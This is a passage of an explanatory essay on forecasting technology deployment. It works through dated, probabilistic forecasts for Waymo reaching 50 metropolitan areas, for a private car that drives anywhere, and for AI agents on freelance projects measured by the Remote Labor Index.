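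Research on AI itself may be the most important case, because an AI company can use its agents to build better ones without first persuading another organization to adopt them. The AI Futures Project relied on this in its November 2026 update. Its forecasters expected AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

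Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind carries some weight because he had been a prominent doubter. In 2025 he argued that models were much less useful than their test scores suggested, because they could not learn on the job the way employees do. On November 13, 2026, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. But computers can check formal proofs, so fast progress there is some of the weakest evidence about progress in other fields.

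People who expect rapid widening also argue that the electricity comparison is imperfect, because a capable agent could write the software, training materials and procedures an organization needs to use it, while a motor could not redesign the factory. This would speed up the slow step itself, but it would not help much where that step is a decision by someone else, such as London's three approvals.

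The forecasts differ partly because they date different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to do tasks, while Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that it will take decades for AI to become the usual way of doing them. AI could beat experts at nearly everything in 2028 and still take until the 2040s to reach most workplaces. They still disagree about whether much better AI would shorten the delay between capability and common use.

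### Observations that would separate the two views

| Observation | If widening stays gradual | If general models change the pace | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to open a new city | Stops falling at the limits set by permits, depots and local cases | Keeps falling in unlike places too | Last stages down from 27 months to about 3, but preparation still takes most of a year |
| Gains on unrelated digital tasks | Arrive field by field | Arrive together | Broad gains on freelance projects, with large differences between tasks inside OpenAI |
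| Pace of AI research | Rises little, because experiments limit it | Rises sharply | METR estimated 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic; Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up |
| Human checks on agents outside AI companies | Remain for years | Fall away as reliability improves | Nearly universal in 2025 |
| Physical work | Lags far behind digital work | Follows within a few years | Waymo lost its freeways, and home robots still depend on people |

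The pace of AI research should count most in the short run, because the earliest forecasts depend on it. The evidence so far is mixed, and the share of code that AI writes isn't enough to resolve it, because people may still direct most of the work.

How often people check agents' work is a better test of the gradual view. In Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. If a similar survey in late 2027 still found this for more than half of agents, even though models had become much better over those two years, organizations would be the likely cause. A share below 20% would be hard to explain if adoption takes decades. These thresholds are judgments, but writing them down now prevents a forecaster from moving them after seeing the result.

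For cars, the most informative places are those unlike Waymo's current cities. Waymo has mostly opened in warm cities, so its quick launches in San Diego and Tampa are weak evidence of how it would do in Minneapolis in January. Denver will have its first winter with driverless taxis in the coming months. If Waymo keeps the service running through the snow and then opens in other cold cities as quickly as it did in Tampa, adding a new domain is taking less work, even when the domain is hard.

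## A worked forecast for driverless cars and for AI agents

A count of cities shows how fast a service is spreading but not how reliable it must become before people can use it everywhere. The frequency model of rare cases and the break-even rule supply that part. Combined with the work of wording a question and checking old forecasts, they make one procedure:

1. Write one question for the narrow milestone and another for the general one, and say whether each is about first use or prevalence.
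2. Find earlier forecasts of the same event, from complete lists where possible, and note which way they missed.
3. Decide whether the event is the first of many domains, a typical one or the last.
4. For the narrow milestone, measure how fast the deployment is widening and identify what limits the next domain.
5. For the general milestone, use the break-even rule to find the failure rate the deployment can afford. Then estimate today's rate and how long the gap will take to close.
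6. Repeat the calculation with at least two rates of progress, and add time for permits, production and anything else that has to come afterwards.
7. Turn the dates into a range with probabilities, and compare it with other people's forecasts.
8. Write down which future observations would move the range.

### Driverless taxis in 50 metropolitan areas

The narrow question for cars is when one company will first sell driverless rides to the public in 50 US metropolitan areas. An area counts even if riders need an invitation. Remote staff may advise the car, but no employee may be in it or following it.

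Waymo is the only company close enough to forecast this way. It had 14 areas on September 1, 2026, by the count that Compton reported. If the count multiplies by g every year, the wait from that date is

ln(50 / 14) / ln(g) years.

| Growth in the number of areas | Waymo reaches 50 | Count on September 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | Mid-2028 | 28 |
| 1.5 times a year | Late 2029 | 21 |
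| 1.25 times a year | Mid-2032 | 17 or 18 |

Waymo's growth in 2026, from five areas to 15, was faster than the rate in any of these rows, but tripling again from 15 would be much harder. If it kept adding ten areas a year, it would reach 50 in spring 2030, close to the middle row. Starting from Herger's count of 13 areas instead of 14 would delay the three dates by only one to four months.

In the slowest row, Waymo opens only three or four areas in a year, which would require something to go wrong. That could happen, as it did to Waymo's rival Cruise. In 2023 S&P Global Mobility, which forecasts the car market, described Cruise as expanding to its seventh city, and General Motors suspended Cruise before the end of the year. On the other hand, the Good Judgment crowd underestimated how fast Waymo would expand.

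Taking both into account, a reasonable forecast is a 25% chance of reaching 50 areas by mid-2028, 50% by late 2029 and 80% by mid-2032. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. The dates come from the formula, but the probabilities are a judgment.

To forecast how many people can hail a driverless taxi, a forecaster should count residents instead of areas. Lambert reported that Waymo's October expansion extended its Los Angeles zone to Torrance and nearly doubled its coverage of eastern Orlando. That expansion would count as growth if the forecaster counted residents.

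### A private car with no list of places

The general question is when a private buyer in the United States will be able to get a car that drives itself wherever a competent driver would go, with nobody ready to take over. The answer depends on when the last domain is solved, so success in Tampa is weak evidence about it.

In California, Waymo's remote staff assist stopped cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. Suppose that a private owner would accept one such stop in 20,000 miles, which is roughly a year and a half of ordinary driving. The car then needs 100 times fewer unhandled cases. (The owner's tolerance is an invented input, and a car that goes everywhere would also meet harder roads than Waymo's do.)

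In the frequency model, cutting the share of new cases 100-fold takes 10,000 times as much experience if s is 2, and a million times as much if s is 1.5, which means a fatter tail. If experience quadruples every year, the waits are

log₄(10,000) ≈ 6.6 years and log₄(1,000,000) ≈ 10 years.

The table adds two other assumptions. In the last row, better general models also make the car mishandle unfamiliar situations a tenth as often, so the share of new cases only has to fall tenfold.

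| Assumption | s = 2 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience quadruples every year | 6.6 years (mid-2033) | 10 years (late 2036) |
| Experience doubles every year | 13.3 years (early 2040) | 19.9 years (late 2046) |
| Experience quadruples, and the car mishandles new cases a tenth as often | 3.3 years (spring 2030) | 5 years (late 2031) |

Quadrupling is a generous assumption. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, and at its present pace of about 260 million miles a year, it would only roughly double that total by June 2027. To quadruple it by then, Waymo would have to average about three times its present weekly mileage.

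A million times Waymo's experience is about 90 years of driving by everyone in the United States. If s is 1.5, there will also be too little real driving to learn from, so the cars will have to learn from simulation or handle unfamiliar cases well without practice.

Waymo's rate of remote help gives a rough check on the model. If s = 2 and experience quadruples every year, the rate should fall by about 16% in a quarter, from 4.9 to 4.1 assists per 1,000 miles. It did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026. This is weak evidence for the slower rows, because it covers only one quarter and many requests concern familiar situations such as dark traffic lights.

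A car that can drive anywhere is also not yet a car on sale. S&P Global Mobility gives two reasons to expect taxis long before private cars:

- From level 3 upward, responsibility for a crash moves from the driver to the carmaker, which makes carmakers cautious.
- The equipment for level 4 adds at least $10,000 to the price of a car. A taxi company can recover that from a car that works 20 hours a day, but few private buyers would pay it.

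If proving the car safe, getting approvals and starting production take two to five years after the technology is ready, the top row of the table gives dates from mid-2035 to late 2041, and the earliest date in the bottom row becomes spring 2032. A fair summary is a 10% chance by spring 2032, a median of about 2038, and a 20% chance that the car comes after 2050 or never. These probabilities are also a judgment. Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project that AI will probably replace the best AI researchers in 2027 should put more weight on the bottom row and move the median several years earlier.

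### What market forecasters expect

Published forecasts also treat the two milestones separately. In its *Autonomous Vehicle Reality Check* (2023), S&P Global Mobility expected that level 5 cars would not be publicly available before 2035, "and probably for some time after that". That fits a median of 2038 but leaves no chance of level 5 cars before 2035. Ruling them out completely looks overconfident for a forecast made 12 years ahead, although S&P based it on interviews with carmakers and their suppliers, who would know about any such car in development.

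S&P Global Mobility also forecast that fewer than 6% of light vehicles sold in 2035 would have any level 4 function, including features that only park the car. It expected worldwide sales of fewer than 800,000 robotaxis that year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Robotaxi L4 Vehicle Sales Market to Reach $54 Billion by 2035* (2026) forecast 1.3 million, which implies an average price of about $41,500.

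The two sales forecasts are closer than they look. GlobalData, another market research firm, thought the combined fleets of Waymo, WeRide, Zoox and similar companies could exceed 20,000 cars by the end of 2026. Even if companies had bought all 20,000 in 2026, annual sales would have to grow by

(800,000 / 20,000)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 51% a year

to reach S&P's ceiling in 2035, and by about 59% a year to reach Counterpoint's number. Both are ambitious rates to keep up for nine years, and a small change in the rate explains the whole difference between them. Prevalence would still be far off. By GlobalData's figure of about 90 million light vehicles sold a year, 1.3 million robotaxis would be 1.4% of the market.

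Market forecasts also change. S&P Global (2025) reported a consensus that levels 4 and 5 would take longer than expected, with mainland China leading the small share of level 4 sales over the next decade. S&P Global's *Autonomy Level Sales Forecast* (2026) runs to 2037 and has a new field for level 5. The public description gives no sales figures, and the new field is not evidence that S&P expects any level 5 cars by then.

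### AI agents on freelance projects

A forecast for AI agents can extrapolate from the Remote Labor Index, which covers a broad range of digital work and measures the share of real freelance projects on which an AI's work is acceptable. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they stop at 100. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no such limit. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20, and 99% has ln(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 4.60. A steady rise in log-odds gives an S-shaped curve in percentages, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top.

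The two scores become

ln(0.025 / 0.975) ≈ −3.66 and ln(0.413 / 0.587) ≈ −0.35.

That is a gain of 3.31 in a little over 12 months, or about 0.267 a month. The waits from November 2026 are then

(2.20 + 0.35) / 0.267 ≈ 10 months for 90%,

(4.60 + 0.35) / 0.267 ≈ 19 months for 99%.

| Pace | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| The past year's | About September 2027 | About June 2028 |
| Half of that | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |

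A line fits any two points perfectly, so two points are weak evidence for a linear trend. The scores in between suggest that the pace changed. The best score was about 4% in February 2026 (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*) and 16.1% in July (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). Log-odds therefore rose by about 0.15 a month until February and about 0.31 a month afterwards. Half of the year's average pace is close to the index's pace in its first few months.

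The agents also had more resources in later tests, which explains some of the rise in scores. Brand and Burnham found that the original agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor if the project needed one, and more than 30 professional applications.

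The starting score is also uncertain because it rests on only six completed projects, 2.5% of 240. If the October 2025 agents would have completed 12 under the later conditions, the pace drops to 0.21 a month, and the waits become about 12 months to reach 90% and 24 months to reach 99%.

The trend line may stop fitting near the top of the scale. Judges compare the AI's work with what one professional delivered, and a second professional would presumably lose some of those comparisons too, so even people may be unable to score 99%. The Center for AI Safety also noted quick jobs that AI still couldn't do in July, such as transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game. On the past year's line, going from 90% to 99% takes only nine months, whereas METR's data on software tasks implied 13 to 22 months for an extra nine of reliability. AI is more likely to reach 99% in late 2028 or 2029 than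 in June 2028.

### Why a score is not adoption

In February 2026 the best scores on three tests of paid digital work were 74%, 30% and 4%. Brand and Burnham compared them:

- GDPval, OpenAI's test, covers 44 occupations and consists mostly of research and writing. AI matched or beat a professional on 74% of its tasks.
- APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. AI completed 30%.
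- The Remote Labor Index covers projects with results that a judge can see or hear, such as video and product design. The best score was 4%.

A forecaster extrapolating GDPval would have expected agents to take over office work far sooner than one extrapolating the Remote Labor Index. Companies did not hand over three-quarters of their office work in February. In all three tests, the agent works from fixed instructions and delivers once, without discussing what the client wants. Brand and Burnham expected even near-perfect scores to change jobs more than replace them, with people planning, delegating and checking while AI carries out the work, as has happened in programming.

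Early evidence from the freelance market is consistent with that. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so both have a commercial interest in the findings.

Partial success at a task can also have little effect on a job. Hong and colleagues expected people to hand over each task only when AI meets the full standard for it. Epoch AI has begun to do this with basic charts. Anson Ho, a researcher there, failed to hand over any of his tasks in an earlier trial, but forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

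### From a score to a date by type of work

The break-even rule gives the score that each kind of work requires. Suppose that a freelance project costs a client $600, which is the average in the index, and that an agent's attempt costs $150. If checking the result costs c and reveals every bad one, the client can hire a professional after a failure. Delegation then pays when

score > (150 + c) / 600.

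If nobody checks the results and a bad one does harm H, the client can accept a failure rate of at most 450 / H. The checking costs and harms below are invented, and the dates come from the log-odds line.

| Kind of work | Score needed | Date at the past year's pace | Date at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client can judge the result for $50 | 33% | Already | Already |
| An expert needs $180 of time to judge it | 55% | January 2027 | March 2027 |
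| Nobody checks, and a bad result costs $5,000 | 91% | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Nobody checks, and a bad result costs $50,000 | 99.1% | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |

With these inputs, some freelance work is worth delegating now, even though the agent fails on most projects. The dates mark when delegation becomes worthwhile on average, and most clients will start later than that. In programming, heavy use followed first use by about a year. Work that requires a company to change its procedures or accept new legal risks will take longer.

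The average score also hides differences between fields. An agent might succeed at 80% of web pages but 5% of musical arrangements, so a forecaster with data on one field should use that field's score and draw a separate line for it.

A general agent also has to manage clients, long jobs and untidy files, which the index does not test. If those abilities arrive along with the scores, general deployment could begin in mid-2028. Adding a year to the half-pace date for 99% gives the end of 2030. A reasonable forecast is therefore a 10% chance of general deployment by mid-2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by 2040. The remaining 20% allows for some occupations proving much slower than the rest. The median is between Sentinel's 2028 for superhuman AI and Erdil's 2040 for full automation, and is far less certain than the dates for checkable projects.

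### Common errors

The easiest error to spot is giving one date for both narrow and general deployment, because the forecast names a year but no places or tasks. In 2025 S&P Global described Tesla's plan to launch the Cybercab as a taxi service inside fixed areas of Texas and California, with level 5 as the eventual aim. A single date for "the Cybercab" would be about right for the taxi service, which began in Texas and Florida in September 2026, but could be wrong by a decade or more for level 5.

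Extending a trend beyond its domain often produces an impossible number. If the number of metro areas Waymo serves doubled every year from 14, it would reach 448 in September 2031, about 60 more than the United States has. Usually the problem is less obvious, and the sign is that every data point comes from easier conditions than the forecast covers, such as warm cities or freelance projects with complete briefs.

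People who treat a demonstration as a product usually leave out the number of attempts. In 2015 a Google test car dealt correctly with a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck with a broom. That one success didn't show how often the car would fail in other unusual situations. Before counting a demonstration as evidence of deployment, a forecaster should look for the failure rate, who chose the test, and whether anyone outside the company is paying for the service.

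The last error is to predict that agents will be late because driverless cars were, without asking who checks the output, how easily they can check it, and how much harm a missed mistake would do. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check that work, so the slow progress of driverless cars is little help in predicting when mathematicians will use such a system. It is also a mistake to expect a car that drives anywhere by 2028 because agents' scores have risen quickly.

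### When to update

Each forecast above predicts what a forecaster should see in 2027.

| Date | Measure | Faster assumption | Slower assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 78% | 61% |
| June 2027 | Waymo's total miles without a human driver | 1.1 billion | 540 million |
| September 2027 | Waymo's metropolitan areas | 28 | 17 or 18 |

A result near one column is a reason to shift probability toward that column's assumption, and a result outside both is a reason to question the method. For example, if the best score on the index is still below 50% in May, the trend probably no longer holds, and the forecaster should check whether some kinds of project have stopped improving.

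Between those dates, most news should change the forecast little. The growth rate already includes new cities and new models that score about where the trend line puts them. News matters more when it removes or creates a limit. For example, California approved a wider Waymo service in August, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026) reported. Anyone who had identified the permit as the obstacle in San Diego could have brought that city's date forward the same day.

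Company plans justify a smaller adjustment. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone on August 4, 2026, it said it would soon begin driverless tests on the city's freeways, "the final step" before taking public riders there. In November it stopped freeway rides in every market. A forecaster who had moved the Dallas freeway date to the end of 2026 because of the announcement would have had to push it back within about three months.
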